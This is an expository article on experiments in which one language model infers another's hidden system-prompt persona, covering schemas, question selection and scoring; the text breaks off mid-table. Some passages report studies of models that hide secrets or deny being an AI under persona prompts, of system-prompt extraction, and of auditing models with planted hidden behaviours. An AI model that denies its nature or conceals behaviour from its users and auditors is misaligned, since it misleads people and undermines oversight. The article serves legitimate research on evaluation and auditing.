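# Inferring a language model's hidden persona from conversation alone

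## What the task is and what it is used for

Hidden persona inference is an experiment in which one language model tries to work out what character another has been told to play. An experimenter gives the first model, the target, a description of a person that includes their job, temperament and interests. A second model, the interrogator, does not see this description. It asks the target questions, reads the replies and describes the sort of person they suggest. The experimenter then scores this guess by comparing it with the original description.

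*Persona Authentication through Generative Dialogue* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early formal statement of the problem, which it calls "persona authentication". In its toy example, a dialogue model is described as a construction worker who enjoys building houses and has five cats. One question about work and one about life outside work reveal the houses and the cats, whereas small talk reveals little except that the model has just come home from work. Few papers since then have addressed the problem directly. The fullest recent version is in *The Pragmatic Persona* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), where a "persona-discovering agent" interviews a target and fills in a profile of it.

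### An invented example

Suppose the experimenter gives the target this instruction: "You teach at a small village school. You have a bachelor's degree. You are orderly and rather shy, and you like watching birds." The interrogator starts by asking how the morning went. The target replies that frost delayed the bus, and that eleven children of four ages spent the first hour in one room. The interrogator then asks about plans that fall through, and the target says it always has a second lesson ready in the drawer. The last question is about a free Saturday, and the target describes a walk along the river with binoculars, preferably alone.

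The word "teacher" never appears in these replies, but the interrogator still guesses a conscientious, introverted primary-school teacher in the countryside who has a master's degree and watches birds. The original description specifies six attributes, or fields of the persona, such as occupation and education. The guess matches all of them except the degree, so it scores 5 out of 6, or 83%.

Some of those five matches are stronger evidence of skill than others. If the only options for location were "urban" and "rural", a random guess would be right half the time, but guessing would rarely produce birdwatching. The interrogator missed education because none of the three questions touched on it.

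### System prompts, personas and black-box access

The village-school instruction is a system prompt, which is text that a language model's deployer places before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. In commercial products, the system prompt also sets out the model's tools, output format and rules for refusing requests. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and sorted their words by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols, and about 3% with identity or persona. These shares are rough, since the automatic sorting agreed with a check on only 35 of 48 sampled passages. Still, a persona in a real product is likely to be a few lines in a long system prompt.

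In experiments, the persona description is often the whole prompt. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) used single sentences such as "You are a classical musician who has toured internationally and recorded multiple albums."

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two uses of "persona" in this literature: role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user and the model adapts its answers to that user. Only role-playing is relevant here. According to the survey, the persona is usually written into the prompt with no further training, so a single underlying model, the base model, can play any number of characters. The base model's own tendencies carry over into every character.

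The interrogator has black-box access to the target. It can send any text that a user could send, choose each question based on earlier replies, and keep the transcript. It cannot see the system prompt, the model's weights, its internal states, or the probabilities of the words it produces. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses this setup but limits its interrogator, called a detective, to ordinary conversation, because a human operator at the other end could spot a trick question and evade it.

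### The four stages

The experiment runs in four stages, and each passes something specific to the next.

1. Assign. The experimenter draws a persona, often from a schema (a fixed list of attributes and their allowed values), and writes it into the target's system prompt. The interrogator receives a target that is ready to talk. The experimenter keeps the persona back as the answer key.
2. Question. The interrogator talks with the target. What comes out of this stage is a transcript.
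3. Infer. The interrogator, or a separate model, turns the transcript into a guess, either a filled-in schema or a free description.
4. Score. The experimenter sets the guess beside the answer key, for the first time, and computes how well they agree.

Questioning and inferring can also run in a loop. In the system that Tang and colleagues built, one component estimates the persona after every reply and another uses the estimate to pick the next question. They call the first job identification and the second verification, and they state the aim of identification as finding the persona P that maximises its mutual information with the dialogue τ:

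I(P, τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | P)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(τ) is the uncertainty about how the dialogue will go, and H(τ | P) is the uncertainty that remains once the persona is known. The difference between the two is large when different personas would produce different dialogues and each persona answers consistently. The question "How are you today?" scores low because a builder and a surgeon can both reply that they are fine.

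Keeping the stages apart makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the transcript holds no clue to the target's education, the fault lies in the questions, and a better reader would not help. If the answer key reaches the interrogator by a route other than the target's behaviour (called leakage), the score is invalid however good the questions were.

### The Big Five and cosine similarity

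Most schemas need some way to write down a temperament, and many researchers borrow the Big Five, the standard trait model in personality psychology. It describes a person by a position on five continuous scales:

- openness: curiosity, creativity, willingness to entertain new ideas
- conscientiousness: self-control, diligence, attention to detail
- extraversion: energy, boldness, sociability
- agreeableness: kindness and readiness to cooperate
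- neuroticism: proneness to anxiety, low mood and irritability

The village teacher is high on conscientiousness and low on extraversion. The prompt leaves the other three scales open, and the target (or its base model) will fill them in somehow.

An occupation is right or wrong, more or less. Two personality profiles, or two paragraphs of description, agree to a degree, and cosine similarity is a common way to put a number on it. Each persona first has to become a vector, which is just an ordered list of numbers. Trait scores are one already. For prose, researchers use an embedding model, a program that converts text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

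cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the value, so a profile of all 1s and a profile of all 5s count as identical.

A cosine similarity of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong guess would score. Suppose the target's traits, in the order above and on a scale from 1 to 5, are 4, 5, 2, 4, 2. A guess of 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the truth, even though it puts extraversion two points too high. A guess of 2, 1, 4, 2, 4 reverses every trait and still scores 0.72, because lists of positive numbers can't point in opposite directions.

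### How it differs from neighbouring tasks

Prompt extraction tries to recover the exact wording of a system prompt, whereas persona inference tries to identify the character the target shows in its behaviour. Extraction often works. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that current technology cannot keep prompts secret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) finds that extraction gets harder as prompts grow longer and more structured, and it puts persona prompts at the simplest level of its scale. An experimenter who wanted only the wording might therefore do better to extract it, but the wording does not show whether the target acts on it.

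To measure a model's default character, researchers question it without assigning a persona, so they have no description to check the result against. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) uses a model without a persona as the baseline for the same model with one. Measuring default character is easy to confuse with inferring an assigned persona, because some papers use the same terms for both. Yang and colleagues, for example, write about "inherent" personas that models reveal in dialogue, but they score against personas they assigned.

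Inferring a hidden persona differs from rating role-play, where the judge already knows the role. In *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), the judge receives a persona description, a question and an answer, and rates how strongly the answer expresses the persona, from 0 for no observable evidence to 4 for dominant evidence. A judge looking for shyness may find it in a short reply that an uninformed reader would attribute to haste. The interrogator has no persona description, so it must work out which of the possible explanations for the reply is right.

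Inferences about a model's hidden persona can be checked against a known answer, because the experimenter wrote the persona beforehand. Inferences about real people's personalities are harder to check, since the "true" scores are themselves measurements. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate Big Five scores from interview transcripts, and every correlation with the participants' measured scores was below 0.26. Some of that shortfall may come from the models and some from the interviews or the measurements, but it is hard to say how much.

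However, the answer key records the persona the experimenter assigned, which may not be the one the target expressed. If the target ignores half its instructions, even a perfect reader of the transcript will lose points.

### Uses

The most direct use is to test whether a persona prompt changes behaviour. If a reader who hasn't seen the prompts cannot tell a shy teacher from a brash salesman, the prompt has probably done little. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) ran a related test with a classifier instead of an interrogator. For each base model, the classifier had to identify which persona had produced a set of answers. It was right 26% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. The persona had a detectable effect on the answers, but a smaller one than the base model did.

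In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tried to infer a single number from conversation rather than a whole persona. A buyer model shopped for headphones for a described consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, and the description named no budget. A second model read only the dialogue and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Across six price levels from $50 to $500, the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the intended values (a slope of 1.00). When the researchers removed mentions of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts, the slope was still 0.93. When the buyer had a confidential dollar figure instead of a character, the slope fell to 0.21. The experiment covers one product and a small set of profiles, but within it, the way the buyer shopped revealed its character even without the biographical details.

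Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people also test the personas they create. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises work in which Park and colleagues built simulated people from two-hour interviews with 1,052 participants, and the simulations reproduced the participants' answers with 85% accuracy. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell 17 simulated committee members apart before building an index from them. It counted a persona as identifiable only if the classifier recognised its responses more often than the chance rate of 1 in 17.

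Skipping that check can lead to wrong conclusions. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network on several base models at once. They could identify an agent's base model from word patterns alone 92% of the time, and its persona 33% of the time. The persona figure is fourteen times chance, so the personas did affect what the agents wrote. But in the runs that mixed four base models, the base model accounted for 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a post attracted, and the persona for 5.6%. Someone who treated those agents as a varied population of people would mostly have been studying differences between models.

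Investigators might also want to trace scam bots. Scammers don't reveal the personas they give their bots, so investigators can't check an inferred persona against the real one. White and colleagues therefore test whether two conversations come from the same bot, without trying to describe its persona.

The remaining use is to rehearse audits, in which researchers look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model whose character nobody has written down. In a rehearsal, researchers plant the behaviour themselves, so they can check what the auditor missed, which they can't do in a real audit. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an automated auditor that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reported that some of Anthropic's test models got their behaviour from system prompts, which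 is also how a target gets its hidden persona.

This use assumes that success on prompted personas carries over to characters that a model acquired in training, which may not be true. The Anthropic researchers caution that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 models and found that behaviours learned from synthetic documents were substantially easier to detect than the same behaviours learned from example conversations. If detection depends this much on how a behaviour was trained, the difference between detecting prompted and trained personas could be at least as large.

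## Writing the hidden persona and giving it to the target

An experimenter can write the hidden persona as a filled-in form, a few sentences of free text, or the name of a character from the target's training data. The format affects how hard the persona is to guess and how precisely the guess can be scored.

If the persona is written by filling in a form, or schema, the experimenter can count the possible personas and mark each field right or wrong. Guessing is easier if the interrogator has seen the allowed values, since picking "teacher" from a list of ten occupations takes less evidence than coming up with it unaided. Anyone publishing a score should therefore say whether the interrogator had seen the schema.

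Free text can hold details that no schema would list, such as the five cats in Tang and colleagues' toy persona. But it has no fixed fields, so it is unclear how much credit a guess of "likes animals" deserves. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, avoided this problem by making the guess a multiple-choice question. A reader saw a dialogue and three biographies and had to pick the target speaker's. The researchers chose two wrong biographies that were similar to the right one, so that an obvious clue would not be enough to identify it. On dialogue from films, a language model trained for the task was right 59% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. When it also saw the other speaker's biography, it was right 82% of the time. Scores on the same dialogues would presumably have been higher if the wrong biographies had been chosen at random.

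A name is the shortest format and the hardest to control, because it brings in details the experimenter didn't write down. For example, "You are Sherlock Holmes" gives the target an occupation, a temperament, a city and a friend.

### Counting the possibilities in a schema

Yang and colleagues' schema has four parts: social role, personality, background and interests. The table lists their values and how many bits each attribute contributes. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An attribute with n equally likely values contributes log₂ n bits.

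| Part | Attribute | Listed values | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social role | Occupation | doctor, lawyer, professor, accountant, software engineer, data scientist, product manager, civil servant, police officer, teacher | 10 | 3.3 |
| Personality | Big Five trait | openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | 5 | 2.3 |
| Background | Education | high school, bachelor's, master's, PhD | 4 | 2.0 |
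| Background | Location | urban, rural | 2 | 1.0 |
| Background | Family status | single, married, living alone | 3 | 1.6 |
| Interests | Hobby | reading, traveling, gaming | 3 | 1.6 |
| Interests | Core value | creativity, family, integrity | 3 | 1.6 |
| Interests | Communication style | direct, emotional | 2 | 1.0 |

If each persona gets one value per row, there are 10 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 21,600 possible personas, or 14.4 bits. If each persona is instead high or low on each of the five traits, the 5 becomes 2⁵ = 32, and the total rises to 138,240 personas, or 17.1 bits. The interviews run for three to five turns, so identifying a persona completely under the smaller count would take about three to five bits per reply. A yes-or-no answer can't carry that much information, but an open-ended reply might.

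These totals are only an illustration. Yang and colleagues call the values "representative" and do not say how they set the traits. They also mention a wrong guess of "abroad" for location. That value is not in their table, so either the list they used was longer than the table or the interrogator could answer outside the list.

The list includes overlapping values, which any schema should avoid. A person can be both "single" and "living alone", so if the answer key says "living alone" and the interrogator correctly works out that the target is single, it still loses the point.

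### Correlated attributes

The count treats a doctor who left education after high school as just as likely as a doctor with a PhD. If the experimenter draws realistic people instead, an interrogator that has worked out "doctor" gets the degree almost for free. It collects two points for one inference, and the persona is easier to guess than the table suggests. The uncertainty about the two attributes together is

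H(occupation, education) = H(occupation) + H(education | occupation)

where the last term is what remains unknown about education once the occupation is known. With independent draws, that term is 2 bits. If every occupation always came with the same degree, it would be 0, and the smaller total would fall from 14.4 bits to 12.4, the equivalent of 5,400 personas. Suppose, less drastically, that 90% of people in each occupation have its usual degree and the rest are spread evenly over the other three. The term is then 0.63 bits and the total 13.0. The table of allowed values would look the same in all these cases.

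When a language model writes the personas, their attributes are often correlated. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) prompts the model for a profession that fits the person's income and hobbies that suit their age and location. This makes the profiles believable, but it also makes each attribute a clue to the others.

Attributes in a published persona dataset may be correlated in unrealistic ways. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) audited a set of one million synthetic Korean personas. Single attributes matched official statistics, but three combinations of attributes did not, including university major with occupation. An experimenter using a published dataset would still have to measure the correlations in the personas they draw.

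Independent draws produce some people who make no sense. *MatrAIx* (2026) avoids this by drawing some attributes conditionally on others, for example education given age. It removes outright contradictions, such as a person whose main language is English but who speaks no English, and keeps unusual cases. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that could also be used on independent draws. Fixed rules exclude impossible pairs, such as an elementary school student who is a lawyer. A language model then labels each remaining persona "natural," "rare but plausible," or "implausible," and the filter discards only the implausible ones.

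For a test of inference, independent draws with a light filter seem the best default, because nearly every field then has to be inferred from its own evidence. The filter still creates some correlation. If the rules bar doctors from having only a high-school education, for example, learning that the persona is a doctor eliminates one of the four degrees. An experimenter who prefers realistic people can keep the correlation and report it, for instance as the mutual information between each pair of attributes. In the 90% example, that would be about 1.4 bits if the four degrees are about equally common overall.

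However, drawing attributes independently removes the correlation only from the answer key, and the target may reintroduce it when playing the persona. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) gave five language models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, then rated the attributes it had not assigned. In the model it reports in most detail, Qwen-2.5 32B, a sad persona seemed more introverted and less open than a happy one, and every occupation except the economist seemed extraverted. Where no stereotype applied, the model tended to seem happy, conscientious, agreeable and open.

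These defaults are a problem for a schema that assigns a single trait. A target told only that it is high in openness will probably seem conscientious and agreeable too, and the interrogator cannot tell which of the three the experimenter assigned. Setting all five traits avoids this ambiguity.

### Characters the model already knows

If the persona is a famous character, both models can answer from memory. The target can rely on what it learned about the character in training instead of the description in its prompt. The interrogator can recognise the character from one distinctive remark and then fill in the job, temperament and interests without inferring them from the conversation.

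Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much the target depends on the name. They took existing role-play benchmarks and replaced the name of the character being played with a neutral placeholder throughout the prompt. The rest of the description stayed, and they restored the name in the replies before scoring so that the scorer would not react to the placeholder. One benchmark, CharacterEval, has 77 characters and 8,032 questions in Chinese, and a trained scoring model rates each reply from 1 to 5. The average scores for staying true to the character were:

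| Target | With name | Without name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Peng and Chen conclude that removing names makes role-play worse. The effect on these averages is small, and only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant. On their other benchmark, a language-model judge also preferred replies written with the name more often than replies written without it.

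The prompts also did little to hide who the characters were. Harry Potter's prompt left out his name but still mentioned Ron and Hermione. In one sample reply, the target playing an unnamed Draco Malfoy talks about Longbottom, Potter and the Remembrall, which would identify the speaker to anyone who knows the books. Peng and Chen acknowledge that other characters' names, nicknames and well-known traits can reveal who a character is, so the experiment may understate how much the targets rely on memory.

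*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests models as readers, using multiple-choice questions about scenes containing mock politeness. In 508 questions, the researchers renamed the characters consistently without changing the dialogue, ranks or relationships. Average scores fell by between 3.54 and 9.74 percentage points for three larger models and a base model not trained for the task, while the trained model's score stayed about the same. *ACTOR* (2026), which tests models on playing characters from books, reports higher accuracy for every model when the prompt includes the book's title and the character's name.

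None of these experiments had an interrogator guess a hidden persona, so they don't show how much a famous name would raise the interrogator's score. They are still enough reason to use invented people instead. Occhipinti and colleagues did this for part of their study by having a language model expand 100 short descriptions from a public collection into biographies of ordinary people, written in the same style as their film biographies.

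### Telling the target how much to reveal

Besides describing who the target is, the prompt needs to specify what the target should do when a question comes close to the answer. The experimenter has roughly four options, shown in the table as they apply to the village teacher.

| Instruction | Possible wording | What the interrogator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer the persona | "Bring up your job and hobbies early on." | Copy down what the target states |
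| Answer naturally | "Reply as this person would." | Ask about the right subjects |
| Avoid naming it | "Never state your job, degree or hobbies outright." | Infer attributes from indirect evidence |
| Deny it | "If anyone asks whether you teach, say no." | Infer attributes despite false statements |

The task changes with how readily the target reveals its persona, so a score in one setting is a poor guide to scores in others. If the target volunteers its persona, a 90% score mostly shows that the interrogator can record what it is told. The same score would be far more impressive if the target denied its persona.

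A target told to "answer naturally" may volunteer its persona. Occhipinti and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, often copied details from its biography into the dialogue, which made the speaker trivially easy to identify. Even a target that volunteers nothing will say "I teach" when asked about its job. An experimenter who wants to test inference from behaviour has to rule out such direct statements, either in the target's prompt or by restricting the questions. Yang and colleagues aim for interviews that draw out clues without the target stating its persona directly.

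*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) has working examples of the two stricter options. One of its models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another adapts its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knows the gender. Both options can accidentally reveal the secret. If the target chats freely about everything except its work, that silence is a clue. If it flatly denies being a teacher but laughs off the suggestion that it is a nurse, the interrogator can learn from the difference. A better instruction would tell the target to respond to true and false suggestions in the same way.

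Small changes in wording can have large effects, judging by related experiments on whether a model playing a human admits to being an AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" under different system prompts. With a plain assistant prompt, most models nearly always said they were an AI. When given a simple role, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most said so less than 50% of the time, and telling them to stay in character lowered the rate further. When told never to admit to being an AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

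*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* found a similar sensitivity in the other direction. Sixteen models playing a neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in 22.7% of their answers to questions about their expertise. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%, while "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Changing "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 12.4%. These wordings may affect disclosure of a persona's job or hobbies differently, because being an AI is a fact about the base model and not part of the persona. Even so, two prompts with the same general intent may not produce the same target.

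### What to record

The exact text of the target's prompt, including the instruction about disclosure, is the most important thing to keep, because a summary in a paper's methods section is a poor substitute. White and colleagues wrote 20 system prompts and made four variants of five of them: two paraphrases, a summary of at most two sentences, and a version with only the first and last sentences. A classifier could tell conversations produced by a summarised prompt from those produced by the original with nearly 99% accuracy, compared with below 80% for the paraphrases and the shortened version.

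Full text also lets readers spot differences between personas that the experimenter didn't intend. In the AI-disclosure study, the neurosurgeon is renowned and has 25 years of experience, while the financial advisor has helped hundreds of clients. The study used only one wording for each persona, and notes that its results therefore compare whole prompts and cannot isolate the effect of the profession.

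Sampling settings control how much the target's replies vary from run to run. White and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per reply for every model. Higher temperatures make the choice of words more random. The record should also include the model's exact version and the date, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

The number of personas determines how far to trust an average. If an interrogator guesses the persona's occupation correctly about half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.25/n) for n independently drawn personas, which is 11 percentage points for 20 personas and 3.5 for 200. Running ten conversations with each of 20 personas gives a less precise estimate than running one with each of 200, because a persona that is easy to guess once will probably be easy every time.

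Recording the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, allows other researchers to repeat the draw of personas. A seed is less reliable for reproducing the target's replies, because a hosted model may answer differently even with identical settings. Saving the personas and full transcripts preserves both, and lets others rescore the guesses without rerunning the interviews.

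## Choosing the questions

A question is useful to the interrogator if different personas would answer it differently. The interrogator doesn't know which persona it is facing, so it has to pick questions by how much it can expect to learn from the answers.

If h is the conversation so far, the best next question q is the one with the largest expected information gain:

IG(q) = H(P | h) − Σₐ p(a | q, h) · H(P | h, q, a)

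H(P | h) is the current uncertainty about the persona P. The sum is the average uncertainty that would remain after the next answer, with each possible answer a weighted by its probability. The gain equals the mutual information between the persona and the next answer, so it is a one-question version of the objective that Tang and colleagues set for a whole dialogue.

### One answer, worked through

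Suppose the schema has ten equally likely occupations, which makes the uncertainty log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The interrogator asks how the morning went, and the target mentions eleven children in one room. Suppose also that a teacher would give an answer like this with probability 0.6, and a person in any of the other nine occupations with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule,

P(teacher | answer) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 0.57

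The probability of "teacher" rises from 10% to 57%, and the probability of each of the other occupations falls from 10% to 4.8%. About 2.34 bits of uncertainty remain, so this answer provided almost one bit of information.

The update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 12 to 9. Another answer that favoured "teacher" by the same ratio would raise the odds to 144 to 9, a probability of 94%, but only if it were new evidence. If the interrogator asks about the children again in different words, the target will mostly repeat itself, so the ratio for the repeated answer will be close to 1.

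Before the question is asked, the chance of an answer that sounds like a teacher's is only 10.5%. Any other answer would lower the probability of "teacher" to 4.5% and leave 3.29 bits of uncertainty. If the interrogator can tell only whether an answer sounds like a teacher's, the question provides 0.13 bits of information on average. Even "Are you a teacher?", answered truthfully, provides only 0.47 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no.

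Open questions can provide more information than yes-or-no questions because each occupation can have its own typical answer. If people in each of the ten occupations give their own typical answer 60% of the time, and otherwise one of the other nine at random, the average gain is 1.08 bits, while a yes-or-no question can provide at most one.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. An interrogator built on a language model can approximate the calculation by writing down a few rival personas, predicting how each would answer several candidate questions, and asking the question on which the predictions differ most. The choice is only as good as the predictions. Picking the best next question also doesn't guarantee the best sequence, because a question that reveals little by itself can make a later one more informative. Searching every sequence is infeasible, so Tang and colleagues trained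 a model to choose the questions.

### A learned question policy

Their experiment dates from 2021, and its models are tiny by current standards. A single model, PersonaGPT, both played the target and worded the interrogator's questions. The researchers made it by training GPT-2 on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between speakers with assigned personas. Each persona has three to five facts, such as "I have 5 cats", from a pool of 6,735.

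One component, the identifier, guesses the facts. It converts the dialogue and every fact in the pool into vectors, then picks the facts closest to the dialogue. The loss that the system minimises in training is

L = max{0, C + d(τ, P⁺) − d(τ, P⁻)} − log p(τ)

Here τ is the dialogue, P⁺ is a fact that belongs to the target, P⁻ is one that doesn't, d is the distance between two vectors, and C is a margin. The first term is called a triplet loss because it compares three things, the dialogue and the two facts. Suppose the margin is 1, and the dialogue is 0.4 from a fact about the target's cats and 0.9 from a fact about somebody else's dogs. The term is then 1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, and training reduces the first distance and increases the second. The term reaches zero once the second distance is at least 1 greater than the first. The last term penalises improbable text, so the system can't lower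 its loss by producing gibberish.

The researchers use the triplet loss in place of mutual information, which they could not compute directly because it requires summing over all possible dialogues. They prove that if the loss reaches zero, and some further assumptions hold, the estimate of p(τ | P) converges to the true value as conversations accumulate. Real training rarely reaches zero loss, so the theorem is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee. The loss still worked well on existing PersonaChat conversations, where the identifier's top guess was correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the best of five models trained with a more conventional loss.

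The other component, the question policy, chooses a topic for each turn, and PersonaGPT turns it into a question. There are 11 topics: family, pets, work, travel, age and gender, hobbies, music, food, films, politics and marital status. The policy is a small neural network whose inputs are the identifier's summary of the dialogue so far and the turn number. It was trained first on conversations in which people had corrected PersonaGPT's questions, then by trial and error in eight-turn conversations, with a higher reward for a lower loss. Rewards from later turns count in full, so the policy can learn to choose topics that help only later in the conversation.

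Tang and colleagues tested the policy on 129 personas not used in training. In the table, precision at 1 is how often the top guess was one of the target's facts. Precision at 5 is the share of the top five guesses that were correct, and recall at 5 is the share of the target's facts that those five guesses included.

| Who asked the questions | Precision at 1 | Precision at 5 | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
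| Learned policy | 83.7 | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| Random choice of topic | 72.9 | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| Another model with its own persona | 69.8 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Human | 68.6 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Aimless chat | 57.4 | 40.0 | 45.1 |

Apart from the human row, every row uses the same identifier, so the differences come from the questions. The learned policy's top guess was right for 108 of the 129 personas, compared with 94 for random topics. That lead is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Random topics beat aimless chat by a larger margin, 15.5 percentage points. In many of the aimless chats, the two models covered only one or two topics. In this experiment, changing the subject regularly helped at least as much as choosing the subject well.

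The human row is not comparable with the others. The human questioners picked facts from a list of 20 candidates, whereas the identifier searched all 6,735. If the list included all the target's facts, five random picks would have found a quarter of them on average. The human questioners also made the guesses themselves, so their scores don't measure the quality of their questions alone.

Most of the 11 topics invite the target to state its facts outright. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish these statements from indirect evidence, such as sarcasm from a persona that likes telling jokes. They also assume that the target answers in good faith.

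### Questionnaires and interviews

Asking about temperament is harder than asking about pets. A convenient option is self-report, in which the target fills out a standard personality questionnaire, rating statements such as "tends to be quiet" from 1 to 5. The alternative is an interview in which the target answers in its own words and someone else does the rating.

*InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on models playing 32 well-known characters, mostly from fiction. The researchers turned each questionnaire item into a question and asked it in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Language models then either converted each answer into a questionnaire rating or read all the answers about a trait and scored the trait as a whole. People who know the characters provided the correct answers. The method covers 14 psychological scales,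 and the table gives results for the two that the researchers examined most closely, with ranges across three rating models.

| Method | Big Five traits correct | All five correct | 16Personalities traits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 63–64% | 7% | 65–66% |
| Self-report after stating reasons | 66–67% | 8–9% | 67–68% |
| Interview, answers rated one at a time | 64–72% | 3–15% | 65–76% |
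| Interview, each trait rated as a whole | 72–77% | 19–31% | 76–81% |

Each trait counts as high or low, so random guesses would be right about half the time. Interviews did best, but much of their advantage came from how GPT-4 rated the answers, not from the open questions alone. For the Big Five, accuracy was 77% when GPT-4 rated each trait as a whole. When it rated the answers one at a time, accuracy was 64%, about the same as for self-report.

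Questionnaires can give consistent results without describing how a model behaves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt set one Big Five trait to an extreme, with adjectives such as "extremely kind", and assigned a task such as planning a trip. The chatbots' scores on three questionnaires agreed closely, with an average correlation of about 0.85. But when 500 people each did the task with one chatbot and rated its personality, their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.58 for agreeableness and only 0.20 to 0.33 for the other traits. Part of the gap may be noise, since only one person rated each chatbot.

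The task also affected which traits people noticed. During social support, participants rated highly agreeable chatbots 4.50 out of 5 on agreeableness and highly disagreeable ones 1.87. During guided learning, they rated extraverted chatbots 3.90 on extraversion and introverted ones 3.60. An interrogator may therefore miss a trait that the target would show clearly in a different conversation.

Later work compared models' self-reports with their behaviour in set tasks. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) found that prompting models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how readily they gave way to a user's opinion. A follow-up with 11 models, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), asked more specific questions, such as whether the model intended to be careful in a particular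 card game. Across tasks on risk, honesty and conformity, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour later in the same conversation, while the best correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.07.

Even the specific questions predicted some kinds of behaviour only when they were asked in the same conversation as the task. In separate conversations, the correlation for conformity fell from 0.47 to −0.07, though for honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Giving the models personas generally made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the lost correlations.

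The interrogator's guesses are scored against the target's prompt, and a target whose prompt includes "extremely kind" can repeat that phrase on a questionnaire. The interrogator may then get a high score for identifying a trait that the target never shows in its behaviour. To find out whether the persona affects behaviour, the interrogator has to create a situation in which the trait would matter. For example, asking a target with a village teacher persona what it does when plans fall through still relies on self-report. The interrogator could instead start planning a school trip with the target, change the date halfway through, and watch how it reacts.

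### Chained questions

A persona prompt may be only a few sentences long, so a persistent interrogator will soon ask about something it doesn't cover. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens then, using a method taken from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. Their interrogators exposed false identities by asking connected follow-up questions, checking facts against other sources, and making suspects repeat their stories.

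An interview begins with ten set questions about matters such as age, work and family. Another 40 questions follow, and each builds on what the target has already said. If the target claims to have taught a certain university course, for example, the interrogator might look up the course and ask whether the post was full-time. It then repeats the original ten questions. A separate model scores the transcript for three kinds of consistency:

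- internal: the target gives substantive answers and doesn't contradict itself
- external: the target makes claims that a web search can check, and the search doesn't refute them
- retest: the target gives the same answers when the opening questions return

Chained questions can expose contradictions that appear only when three or more answers are compared. One target named its spouse, later said that a person of that name had died in 2004, and then said that it had married in 2018.

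Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 people and eight groups of persona-playing models, with ten personas per group. The project page for an earlier version, *PICon*, lists seven groups because it omits Nemotron Personas. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the people and four of the groups.

| Group | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
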